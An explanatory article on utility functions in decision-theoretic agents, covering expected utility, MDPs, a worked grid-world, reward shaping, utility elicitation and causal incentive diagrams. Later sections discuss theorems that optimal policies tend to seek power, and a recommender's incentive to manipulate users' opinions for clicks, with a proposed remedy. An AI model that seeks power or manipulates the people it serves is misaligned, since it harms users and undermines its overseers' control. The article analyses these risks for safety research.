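# Explicit utility functions in decision-theoretic agents, and how well they predict behaviour

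## What is an explicit utility function, and how does an agent use one?

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, so that an agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. Economists and philosophers mostly use such functions to describe people, who don't have an explicit table of these numbers. In some artificial agents, though, the function is written into the program. A doctor or an engineer assigns values to outcomes such as a cured patient or a wasted minute, and the program looks for the action with the highest average score. Researchers have built medical advisers, spoken dialogue systems and robot planners this way. Anyone with access to such a program can read its function and change it. Whether they can also use the function to predict what the agent will do depends partly on what the numbers mean and partly on what else the program needs before it can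 choose.

### Preference and expected utility

An agent prefers A to B when it ranks A as more desirable. If the agent can compare every pair of options (completeness) and its comparisons never run in a circle (transitivity), then we can number a finite set of options so that better options get larger numbers. These numbers show only the order of the options, so 1, 2 and 300 represent a ranking of three options as well as 1, 2 and 3 do.

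Choice under uncertainty depends on how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, as well as on how it ranks them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows how to measure strength of preference, using a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Amsterdam is given a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. The traveller is then offered a choice between Bangkok and a lottery over the other two cities, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5, its utility would be 4. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, but the relative distances between the utilities are the same on both scales.

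The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) · U(o)

Here the sum runs over the outcomes o, and P(o | A) is the probability of o if the agent does A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it keeps the walker dry but encumbered, which has utility 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has utility 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. The expected utility of taking it is 5 and that of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8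 = 4.4 against 4. Knowing only how an agent ranks the outcomes is therefore not enough to predict whether it will take the umbrella.

The standard justification for averaging utilities is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in an appendix to the 1947 edition of their book on game theory (Smith and von Winterfeldt, 2004, *Decision Analysis in Management Science*). The theorem adds two conditions to completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in preference, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same chance of some third outcome never reverses the preference between them. If an agent's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions, the expected values of some utility function rank the lotteries as the agent does. That function is unique apart from the choice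 of zero and unit.

The theorem guarantees only that preferences meeting its four conditions are consistent, and these can include preferences for terrible things. Many ordinary preferences violate the conditions. In an example that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, many people take $2,400 for certain over a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No utility function yields both choices, so an engineer has none to copy from a person who makes them. Smith and von Winterfeldt report that the people who violated the conditions included Leonard Savage, the statistician who extended the theorem to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities.

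Philosophers dispute whether someone whose choices fit a utility function really has one, since other descriptions may fit the same choices. This dispute doesn't arise for a program that computes expected utilities and picks the action with the highest one, because the function is written in its code.

### Outcomes with several attributes

Most outcomes matter in several respects, or attributes, such as cost, time and survival. Ten yes-or-no attributes already make 1,024 different outcomes, and nobody wants to score each one. Authors of utility functions therefore usually assume an additive form:

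U(x) = w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(xᵢ)

Each uᵢ scores one attribute by itself, often from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. The weight wᵢ sets how much a change in that attribute counts relative to changes in the others. Analysts usually find the weights by asking people about trade-offs.

The sum is valid only under additive independence, which means that preferences over gambles depend only on the probabilities of each attribute taken separately, not on how the attributes are combined. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) gives a case where this fails. Being healthy and wealthy has utility 5, healthy and poor 2, sick and wealthy 1, and sick and poor 0. One gamble makes all four combinations equally likely, and another gives even chances of having both goods or neither. Each offers a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth,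 but the first has an expected utility of 2 and the second 2.5, because this person values having both goods more than the sum of their separate values.

The example does pass a weaker test. This person prefers health to sickness at any level of wealth, and wealth to poverty in any state of health, which is the sort of thing an interviewer would check. Shoham (2013), in *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks*, shows that changing just one number, the 5, to 3 would make the utilities additive, with health contributing 2 and wealth 1. An agent given those weights to act for this person would be indifferent between the two gambles, though the person is not. As a compromise between a single sum and a full table, Bacchus and Grove study utility functions that add up scores for overlapping groups of attributes, so that health and wealth could share one term while everything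 else stays separate.

### Influence diagrams

To make a choice, an agent needs a utility function, probabilities, a list of its options, and some record of what it will know when it chooses. An influence diagram puts all of this in one graph. *Flexible Policy Construction by Information Refinement* (2013) credits the idea to Ronald Howard and James Matheson, two founders of decision analysis. Chance nodes stand for uncertain quantities and carry probability tables, decision nodes stand for choices, and a value node holds the utility function. An arrow from a chance node into a decision node means that the decision-maker will see that quantity before choosing.

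In a diagram of the umbrella decision, Weather and Forecast are chance nodes, Take Umbrella is the decision node, and Satisfaction is the value node. Arrows run from Weather to Forecast, from Forecast to Take Umbrella, and from both Weather and Take Umbrella to Satisfaction. If the first set of utilities and the 0.6 chance of rain still apply, and the forecast is right 80% of the time in either weather, then the probability of rain after a forecast of rain is 0.48/0.56, about 86%. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of 1.4, against 5 for taking it. After a dry forecast, the probability of rain is 27%, and leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 7.3. The best policy is to follow the forecast, which gives an expected utility of 6, compared with 5 without a forecast. The walker now leaves the umbrella at home after a dry forecast, even though the utility function is the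 same.

A policy for an influence diagram has one rule for each decision, and solving the diagram means finding the policy with the highest expected utility. *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams* (2012) uses the oil wildcatter problem as its example, in which a prospector decides whether to test a site and then whether to drill. The solution is to test, and to drill only if the test shows an open or a closed pattern. When a diagram has several utility nodes, the usual convention is to add their values, which again assumes that utility is additive.

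### Markov decision processes

Influence diagrams suit problems with a few decisions in a known order. For an agent that acts repeatedly, researchers in AI planning more often use a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s, a, s′) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores each step, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future. A policy gives an action for each state.

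In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) describe an office robot that fetches mail, brings coffee and tidies a laboratory. The state consists of the robot's location, the tidiness of the lab, the presence of mail and a few other features. A move to the next room might succeed 90% of the time and otherwise leave the robot where it was.

The agent maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. It cannot simply grab the largest immediate reward, because an action also determines where it will stand next. The Bellman equation deals with this. The value of a state, under the best policy, is the highest figure that any action offers when one adds its immediate reward to the discounted value of the state that follows, averaged over the states that might follow. In the notation of *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), slightly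 simplified:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V appears on both sides of the equation, so a program can start with a guess for V, compute the right-hand side for every state, and repeat with the results as the new guess until the values converge. The best action in each state is then the one that attains the maximum.

The discount factor can matter as much as the rewards. Suppose the robot has time for only one job, and can earn 6 by tidying now or 10 by delivering a coffee three steps later. With γ = 0.9, the coffee is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the robot fetches it. With γ = 0.8, the coffee is worth only 5.12, so the robot tidies. The sum over time is also an additive utility function, with time steps in place of attributes, so it cannot express a preference for evenly spread rewards, for example, unless the state includes a record of past rewards.

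In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent cannot see the state directly. It receives observations whose probabilities depend on the state in a known way, and it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. Its policy maps beliefs to actions. Boutilier and colleagues give their robot a sensor that reports mail 92% of the time when there is some and 5% of the time when there is none. If the robot is in the mailroom and starts with a 50% probability that there is mail, it should raise that to 95% after a positive report or lower it to 8% after a negative one. Predicting the robot's next action requires knowing this belief as well as the rewards.

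A planner is a program that computes a plan or policy from such a model and its reward function. Some planners do this at every decision, while others solve the whole problem beforehand and store the answer. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually learns a policy by trying actions. A training procedure adjusts the policy, often a neural network, so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the goal as maximizing the expected sum of rewards, which is also a planner's goal. But once training is over, the policy can run without the reward function.

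The three robots respond differently when someone edits the utility function. If the coffee reward is set to zero, a robot that plans at every step stops fetching coffee at once. A robot with a stored plan stops after someone reruns the solver, and the robot with the trained policy continues until someone retrains it. In situations that training rarely reached, the trained robot's behaviour depends on how its network generalizes, which nobody can work out from the rewards alone.

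### A decision worked by hand

Take the smallest interesting problem: two acts and two states. Act 1 pays a in state 1 and c in state 2, and act 2 pays b in state 1 and d in state 2. Let p be the probability of state 1. Act 1 has the higher expected utility when

pa + (1 − p)c > pb + (1 − p)d

Collect the terms in p on one side, and this becomes p(a + d − b − c) > d − c. If act 1 is better in state 1 and act 2 is better in state 2, the bracket is positive, and one can divide by it:

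p > (d − c) / (a + d − b − c)

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this reasoning to the question of whether to treat a patient who may or may not have a disease. Call the benefit of treating a sick patient B = a − b, and the harm of treating a healthy one H = d − c. The threshold is then H/(B + H), or 1/(1 + B/H), the form that Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give. An illustration in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* supplies costs, which become utilities with a minus sign:

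| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | a = −15 | c = −5 |
| Do not treat | b = −95 | d = 0 |

The benefit is 80 and the harm 5, so the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%. Doubling all four utilities doesn't change the threshold. The two acts are almost equally good near the threshold, so small errors there reduce expected utility only slightly.

A doctor can also use the threshold to see when a test is pointless. In a case from the National Academies Press, the probability of disease is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. Both exceed the 6% threshold, so the doctor treats either way. Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and testing and another between testing and treating without testing.

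Djulbegovic and colleagues report that doctors have made little use of the model because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones they act on. They attribute this gap partly to misuse. The formula assumes that the utilities do not depend on p, and an analyst who defines a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, counts that event twice.

### Three comparisons

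People who ask whether a utility function was "right" may mean whether it matched the agent's behaviour, its author's intention, or the wishes of the people the agent affects. Suppose a program uses the costs in the table to advise on a patient with an 8% probability of disease. The function scores treating at −5.8 and not treating at −7.6. If the program still advises against treatment, its behaviour doesn't match its function. There may be a bug, or the program may be using an approximate solution, which can be sensible when an exact one takes a lot of computation.

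Suppose instead that the program advises treatment, but its author typed 95 for an untreated disease when they meant 59. With 59, the threshold would have been about 10%. The program followed its function, and a careful reader of the function would have predicted the advice, but the author didn't intend it.

The author may instead have meant to type 95 but underestimated how much the patient dreads the treatment. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor to the model for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment relative to those of the disease. For a patient who gives them double weight, the threshold doubles to about 12%, so at 8% this patient would rather go without treatment. Someone has to ask the patient, because correcting the program's arithmetic or checking the author's typing would not help.

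When a utility function covers many patients, asking them about their preferences is not enough to define it. Utilities derived from different people's preferences have no common unit, so whoever adds them into a single function must choose how to weight each person's utility. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not determine those weights.

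## How much can be predicted from the function before the problem is solved?

What an agent does next depends on its utility function, but also on its model, the available actions, the time horizon and the method of solution. In a small problem, one can see how the function affects behaviour by changing one number in the reward function, solving the problem again, and noting when the policy changes. For larger problems, theorems allow some predictions about behaviour without solving the problem first.

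### A robot in a small grid

*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a robot in a grid of twelve squares:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | | exit, +1 |
| Row 2 | | wall | | exit, −1 |
| Row 1 | start | | | |

The run ends when the robot reaches either exit. The robot receives a reward of r for each step it spends on any other open square, and it maximizes the undiscounted sum of its rewards. It can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the chosen direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. If the wall or the edge of the grid blocks it, it stays where it is.

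The square in column 3 and row 1 is written (3,1). A robot there has two ways to the +1 exit. The shortcut goes up through (3,2) and takes three moves if nothing goes wrong, but it passes beside the −1 exit. The detour goes left and around the wall, and takes seven. With r at −0.04, as in the textbook, the robot takes the detour, which has a slightly higher expected utility. In *MDP*, Hahsler solved the grid in code and found an expected utility of 0.651 for moving left from (3,1) and 0.633 for moving up.

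For any fixed policy, the expected utility is r times the average number of steps, plus the average payment at the exit. From (3,1), the detour takes 8.42 steps on average and has an average exit payment of 0.948. The shortcut takes 4.13 steps and has an average exit payment of 0.756. The detour is therefore better if

8.42r + 0.948 > 4.13r + 0.756

which holds when r is above −0.0448. Every policy gives a straight line of this kind, and the optimal policy is the one whose line is highest at the given r. It stays optimal until another line crosses it, and then the robot's behaviour changes at once. Solving for all the crossings gives nine thresholds:

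| Threshold for r | Square | Best move below it | Best move above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6497 | (3,2) | right, into the −1 exit | up |
| −1.5643 | (3,1) | right | up |
| −0.7311 | (1,1) | right | up |
| −0.4526 | (4,1) | up, into the −1 exit | left |
| −0.0850 | (2,1) | right | left |
| −0.0448 | (3,1) | up | left |
| −0.0274 | (3,2) | up | left, into the wall |
| −0.0221 | (4,1) | left | down, into the edge |
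| 0 | several | towards the +1 exit | away from both exits |

The calculation is short at (4,1), directly below the −1 exit. Moving up takes the robot into the exit 80% of the time and to (3,1) 10% of the time. Moving left swaps these two figures, and either way the robot stays put the remaining 10% of the time. So moving up is better exactly when (3,1) is worth less than −1. Just below the threshold, (3,1) is worth 3.487r + 0.578, which equals −1 at r = −0.4526. If the reward per step, r, is lower than that, the robot takes the bad exit because walking to the good one would give it a lower expected total.

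Specialists have made mistakes even on this grid, which has only nine squares where the robot has to choose. The textbook gives two of the thresholds as −1.6284 and −0.4278, but these calculations give −1.6497 and −0.4526. Its other two thresholds, −0.0850 and −0.0221, match these calculations. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021), a set of lecture notes that uses the same grid, has the robot at (3,2) move up for every r below −1.6284, although the robot does better to leave by the −1 exit when r is below −1.6497.

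The thresholds are very unevenly spaced. The penalty per step can rise from 0.09 to 0.45 without changing the policy, but a rise from 0.04 to 0.05 makes the robot at (3,1) go up the shortcut, and its chance of ending in the −1 exit rises from about 3% to about 12%. As with the treatment threshold, a small error near this threshold loses little expected utility, but it matters more to an author who wants to foresee accidents.

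Some of the moves would be hard to guess from the rewards. When r lies between −0.0274 and 0, a robot at (3,2) keeps driving into the wall until it slips up or down. This is slow, but each step lowers its total reward only slightly, and the robot can't slip into the −1 exit while doing it. When r is positive, the robot never leaves the grid, because every extra step adds to its total.

### The same function in a different problem

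When r is −0.04, the robot at (3,1) goes left. Its choice can change even if the reward function stays the same. With perfectly reliable motors, it would go up, because the shortcut would no longer be dangerous. It would also go up if someone blocked the move to the left, because up is its next best action.

A time limit has the same effect. If the run ends after three moves, the robot has to go up to have any chance of reaching the +1 exit. *Making Complex Decisions* points out that a limit of 100 moves leaves plenty of time for the safe route. Under a fixed limit, the best move from a square can also change as time runs out. An observer would then see the robot behave differently in the same square, and nothing in the reward function would explain the change.

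Behaviour also depends on the solver. A planner that starts with a value of zero for every square and stops after three rounds of Bellman updates has in effect looked three moves ahead, and it goes up. Hahsler's program needed 58 rounds before the values stopped changing. When several actions tie, the choice depends on the solver's tie-breaking rule, not on the function. Ties occur in most squares when r is positive, because a robot at no risk of leaving can wander in any direction.

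The discount factor, γ, determined whether the office robot fetched coffee or tidied, and an exercise in *Making Complex Decisions* shows how sensitive a choice can be to it. The agent chooses between two paths. The first gives a reward of 50 immediately and then −1 on each of the next 100 steps, and the second gives −50 immediately and then +1 on each of those steps. The chapter compares this to a decision about dumping pollutants into a lake. Without discounting, the second path is better, with a total of 50 against −50. With discounting, the agent takes the second path only if γ is above about 0.984, so changing γ from 0.99 to 0.98 reverses the decision.

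### Different functions with the same policy

The reward for a step can be interpreted only relative to the other rewards, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the optimal policy. With exit rewards of +10 and −10 and a step reward of −0.4, the robot behaves exactly as it did with exit rewards of +1 and −1 and a step reward of −0.04. But if the exit rewards stay at +1 and −1, a step reward of −0.4 makes the robot take the shortcut.

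Adding the same number to every reward can change which policy is best. It makes no difference in a single decision, where it only moves the arbitrary zero point of the utility scale, or in an MDP that goes on forever with discounting, where every policy gains the same amount. But in the grid, a policy that takes more steps collects the added amount more often. With 0.05 added to every reward, the reward for each step becomes +0.01, and the robot stays in the grid forever.

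In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a much larger family of harmless changes. They were interested in shaping, where a designer adds extra rewards to guide a learning agent towards its goal. To use their method, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. In the notation of the lecture notes *Inverse RL*, the extra reward for going from s to s′ is

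F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gets a bonus for moving to a state with a higher potential and pays for moving back. To see why this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, add up the discounted bonuses along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀) and a final term. The final term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a problem with terminal states and no discounting, every terminal state needs a potential of zero. The total bonus then depends only on where the agent starts, so from a given state it changes every policy's total by the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change.

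Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward without this form changes the optimal policy in at least some MDPs. In outline, suppose that every path from each state s collected the same total bonus, G(s). The bonus for a first step from s to s′ would then be G(s) − γG(s′), because that bonus plus γG(s′) must equal G(s). This is the formula above with Φ = −G. So if a bonus does not fit the formula, some state must have two paths with different total bonuses. One can then build an MDP in which these paths are the only options and the original rewards favour the path with the smaller bonus by less than the difference between the two bonuses. Adding the bonus to that MDP reverses the agent's choice.

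Two small changes to the grid show how misleading a function's appearance can be. The first adds the change in potential to the reward for each move, where a square's potential is −0.2 times its distance in moves from the +1 exit, and both exits have potential zero. This is harmless, because the bonuses and penalties on every completed run from the start add up to exactly 1, whatever its route or exit. Yet it looks like a serious mistake, because the robot gets 0.4 extra for stepping from (3,2) into the −1 exit. The second change keeps the bonuses for approaching the +1 exit but drops the penalties for moving away, which may seem kinder to a robot that slips. The robot then does better by going back and forth forever between (1,2) and (1,3) than by leaving through either exit, because each round trip gains at least 0.2 in bonuses and loses about 0.11 in step penalties.

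The converse shows only that a change of the wrong form can alter the optimal policy in some MDP, so such a change may still leave the policy intact in a particular one. For example, raising the step penalty from 0.1 to 0.4 does not fit the formula but leaves the robot's policy unchanged, though one has to solve the grid to know that.

### Keeping options open

Another group of theorems concerns what the optimal policies for many reward functions have in common. For example, suppose an agent at a fork can go left, to a room with one door, or right, to a room with two. The left room's door leads to dead end A, and the right room's doors lead to dead ends B and C. The agent cannot turn back, and only the dead ends give any reward. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the dead ends in six different orders. The highest reward is on the right in four of them, so the agent goes right for four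 of these reward functions and left for two.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). It applies when the possible futures after one action include a copy of those after another, and the agent has no other route to the states involved. In the example, relabelling A as B and the left room as the right room turns the left-hand future into one of the two on the right. Under these conditions, for every discount factor, the action with more possible futures is optimal at least as often as the other across most reward functions. If the agent also cannot return to the fork after taking the action with fewer futures, the other action usually leads to more "power", which Turner and colleagues define roughly as the value an agent could achieve from a state, averaged over many reward functions.

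"Most" here is counted over every possible way of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states, as with the dead ends. By the theorem, at least as many of these rearrangements favour the broader action as favour the narrower one. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), acknowledges that what optimal policies "tend" to do seems to depend on one's beliefs about which reward function the agent has. It answers that the result does not require any such uncertainty, because the rearrangements can start from a single known function.

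This answers the worry about beliefs, but the theorem is still not a good guide to a function that someone has already written. People do not choose reward functions by shuffling rewards among states, and many of the shuffled versions are functions that nobody would write. A particular function may well be one of the exceptions. If each step in the grid subtracts 2 from the total reward, the robot heads for the nearest exit and gives up every other option, as anyone who solved the grid would know. The theorem is more useful to someone who doesn't know the function, or who suspects that the agent is maximizing something other than what its author intended.

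The theorem's conditions also limit where it applies, because real options are seldom exact copies of one another and a small difference in timing can matter. If dead end A were one move away and the other two were two moves away, an agent with a low discount factor would often go left to get its reward sooner. The theorem also describes optimal policies, so applying it to an agent that learned its behaviour or solves its problem approximately requires a further argument.

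### Incentives in a causal diagram

Researchers can sometimes make predictions about a specific agent before anyone has filled in the numbers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, which are influence diagrams where an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. As in other influence diagrams, arrows into the decision show what the agent sees before it chooses.

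One of their examples is a system that selects posts for a user and tries to get as many clicks as possible. Its diagram has these arrows:

- original opinions → the system's model of the user's opinions → posts shown
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts shown → influenced opinions
- posts shown → clicks
- influenced opinions → clicks

The system decides which posts to show, and its utility is the user's clicks. It has an imperfect model of the user's opinions, and reading the posts may change those opinions. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want the system to make the user's opinions more extreme in order to get more predictable clicks.

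A variable has value of information if the agent could get a higher expected utility by seeing it before deciding. To test for this, one draws an arrow from the variable to the decision, if there isn't one, and checks whether the variable could still be informative about utility when the decision and everything else the agent sees are known. A path of arrows between the variable and the utility, whichever way the arrows point, carries no information if it runs through a known variable in a chain (X → W → Y) or a fork (X ← W → Y). It also carries none if two of its arrows meet at a variable (X → W ← Y) and neither that variable nor any of its effects is known. If no path carries information, the variable has no value of information.

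The model of the user's opinions passes the test because a path leads from it back to the user's original opinions, which are unknown, and then through the influenced opinions to the clicks. The original opinions also pass, so the system could benefit from better data about its user. But if the system could observe them directly, they would block the path from the model, and the model would no longer be useful.

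A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to some change in it, whether or not the agent observes the variable directly. A variable can have this incentive if a path still follows the arrows from it to the decision after the arrows from worthless observations to the decision are deleted. One such path runs from the user's original opinions through the model to the posts, so the choice of posts may depend on what the user thought beforehand. Designers would like an agent to respond to its shutdown button, but they may not want it to respond to somebody's race.

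An instrumental control incentive exists when the agent's effect on a variable matters to its utility. A diagram permits one if a path along the arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. The path from posts through influenced opinions to clicks meets this condition, so the system may have an incentive to change what the user thinks, for instance by showing posts that provoke strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict. The system would also benefit if it could set the user's original opinions, but no path leads from the posts to them. An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), considers these matters separately, first whether control would help the agent and then how its decision can affect the variable.

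The diagram also suggests a remedy. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences to make the predictions. Changes in the user's opinions then no longer affect the utility, so the system has no incentive to cause them, but it still has a reason to choose posts that the user would like.

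Their other main example shows why it is useful to test for information and response separately. A university uses a program to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the hypothetical diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and this affects their grades. Gender has no effect on grades and is no use for predicting them. Adding race as an input would not improve the predictions either, because the program already has the school. But race still has a response incentive, because a change of race could change the school and therefore the prediction. In this setting, a response incentive means that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that a student's prediction would sometimes have been different had their race been different. If the university withholds the high school from the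 program, the incentive disappears, but adding race as an input would then improve the predictions.

Everitt and colleagues prove that each test is sound, meaning that no choice of numbers can produce the incentive if the required path is missing, and complete, meaning that some choice of numbers does if the path is present. A missing path therefore supports a much firmer prediction than a present one. Even then, the prediction is about incentives, and behaviour can differ. If a variable has no response incentive, at least one optimal policy ignores it, but another optimal policy may not, and the solver may return either.

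### Magnitudes and missing arrows

The diagrams contain no quantities, so they cannot show how strong an incentive is or which of two conflicting incentives will prevail. Suppose post A would get 5 clicks from a group of users and leave their opinions unchanged. Post B would get 4, but it would also make the users angrier, which leads to extra clicks. The system shows A if the anger adds half a click and B if it adds two. The diagram is the same in both cases and permits a control incentive on the users' opinions. A designer who wants to know whether the system will actually provoke people has to estimate the size of the effect and solve the problem.

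Side effects are another gap in what can be predicted. An agent has no control incentive on a variable that doesn't affect its utility, but its best policy may still change that variable incidentally. Under the redesigned objective, the system gains nothing by making opinions more extreme, but it will still show posts that do so if they have the most predicted clicks.

All of these conclusions depend on the diagram being correct. The remedy for the recommender works only if the separate model predicts what the user would have clicked on with their original opinions. If its training data come from people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, its predictions reflect that change, and the incentive can return through an arrow missing from the diagram. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict clicks on each post as if it were offered by itself. The grade predictor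 could fail in a similar way, because even without the high school as an input, one of its remaining inputs may be correlated with race in a way the university did not expect.

Relationships that change over time are also hard to draw as a fixed set of arrows. The tests cover a single decision, although choosing a whole policy for an MDP can count as one. Everitt and colleagues note that designers often know the causal relationships because these follow from how they built the agent and its objective. This is true of the arrow from the system's model to the posts, but the arrow from the posts to the user's opinions depends on how people react to what they read. The prediction of manipulation depends on that second arrow.

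## How are utilities and weights obtained from people, and what goes wrong?

So far, the step reward in the grid and the costs in the treatment table were given. In practice, someone has to get such numbers by questioning a doctor, a patient or a customer, who rarely has them ready. This process is called elicitation. Much of the evidence on elicitation comes from medicine, where researchers usually put states of health on a scale with death at 0 and perfect health at 1.

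### Four ways of asking

King, Tsevat and Roberts (2009), in *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health*, asked 165 people with cerebral aneurysms, which are weak bulges in arteries of the brain, to value their own current health. They used three methods, among others. Suppose that one patient gives exactly the average answers:

- **Direct rating.** The patient marks a point on a 10-centimetre line that runs from death to perfect health. A mark at 6.7 cm gives a utility of 0.67.
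- **Standard gamble.** The patient imagines a treatment that either cures everything or kills at once. As with the traveller's lottery over cities, the interviewer adjusts the risk until the patient is indifferent. If that happens at a 22% risk of death, current health has a utility of 0.78.
- **Time trade-off.** The patient chooses between 20 years in current health and a shorter life in perfect health. If 16 healthy years are just as good, then 20u = 16, and u is 0.80.

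Only the standard gamble follows directly from the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. The time trade-off also assumes that every year counts equally. If this patient discounts later years by a factor of 0.95 a year, the four years given up at the end matter less, and the same answer implies a utility of 0.87. The patient gives up nothing in a rating, so it is unclear what a centimetre of the line is worth.

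Few people would risk death for a slightly better cosmetic result, so interviewers sometimes link two gambles. Wang, Jackson and colleagues (2025) did this with women who were considering or undergoing breast reconstruction, in *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*. Suppose a woman is indifferent between a fair result and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best result and a 20% chance of no reconstruction. A second gamble, between the best result and death, gives no reconstruction a utility of 0.86 on a scale where death is 0 and the best result is 1. The fair result then has a utility of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.86 = 0.972.

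Weights call for another procedure, swing weighting. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, uses the example of someone choosing among three cars:

| | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $16,100 | $16,000 | $15,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance (0–10) | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Style (0–10) | 7 | 5 | 4 |

The buyer first imagines a car with the worst entry in every row, and says which attribute they would most like to raise to its best entry. Suppose they pick performance. The swing from 5 to 8 gets 100 points, and the buyer scores the other swings against it, giving perhaps 80 to style, 50 to fuel economy and 20 to a saving of $200. Dividing each score by the total of 250 gives weights of 0.40, 0.32, 0.20 and 0.08. If each attribute is scored from 0 for the worst of the three cars to 1 for the best, the weighted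 totals are 0.92 for the Accord, 0.20 for the Saturn and 0.08 for the Cavalier.

### The same state with different utilities

If the three health methods measured the same thing, their answers would agree apart from noise. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Dermatology patient-derived health utility of facial angiofibroma associated with tuberous sclerosis complex*, interviewed 100 patients at skin clinics in Sydney, who imagined living with blindness or with facial angiofibroma, a condition that causes benign red bumps on the face. The mean utilities were:

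| | Rating | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness in both eyes | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Blindness in one eye | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Moderate facial angiofibroma | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

These gaps are large enough to change decisions. An operation that cured blindness completely but killed 20% of patients would have an expected utility of 0.80. A program would recommend it to a blind patient if it used utilities from the ratings or the time trade-off, but not if it used those from the standard gamble. The method also changes how minor conditions compare with death. For equal periods of time, curing 100 people of moderate facial angiofibroma counts as much as saving 32 lives according to the ratings, 12 according to the time trade-off and 9 according to the standard gamble.

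Morimoto and Fukui (2007), in *Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble*, reviewed 164 articles and found a strong tendency for ratings to give the lowest utilities and standard gambles the highest. They also mention studies that converted ratings into the other two measures with satisfactory results. Conversion may work for group averages, but it is much less promising for individual patients. Among the patients without cognitive impairment in King and colleagues' study, the correlation with the time trade-off was only 0.36 for the standard gamble and 0.19 for ratings.

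The answers disagree partly because the questions are about different things. Answers to a standard gamble depend on a person's attitude to risk, which a rating leaves out. *Robustness of Multiple Objective Decision Analysis Preference Functions* (Klimack, 2002) compared preference functions for guaranteed outcomes with those for gambles in military decisions. It found that they differed by significantly more than the error in eliciting them, so asking more carefully would not have closed the gap.

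Ratings also depend on which other outcomes are on the scale. When Wang and colleagues left death off the scale, most women put no reconstruction at the bottom because they liked it least, so its median rating was 0 out of 100. In the standard gamble, which included death as a possible outcome, no reconstruction had a median utility of 0.86. Adding death to the rating scale led 17 of 39 women to put all nine other outcomes at or near 100. That made it hard to tell which of those outcomes they preferred, so their ratings would be of little use to an agent choosing between types of reconstruction.

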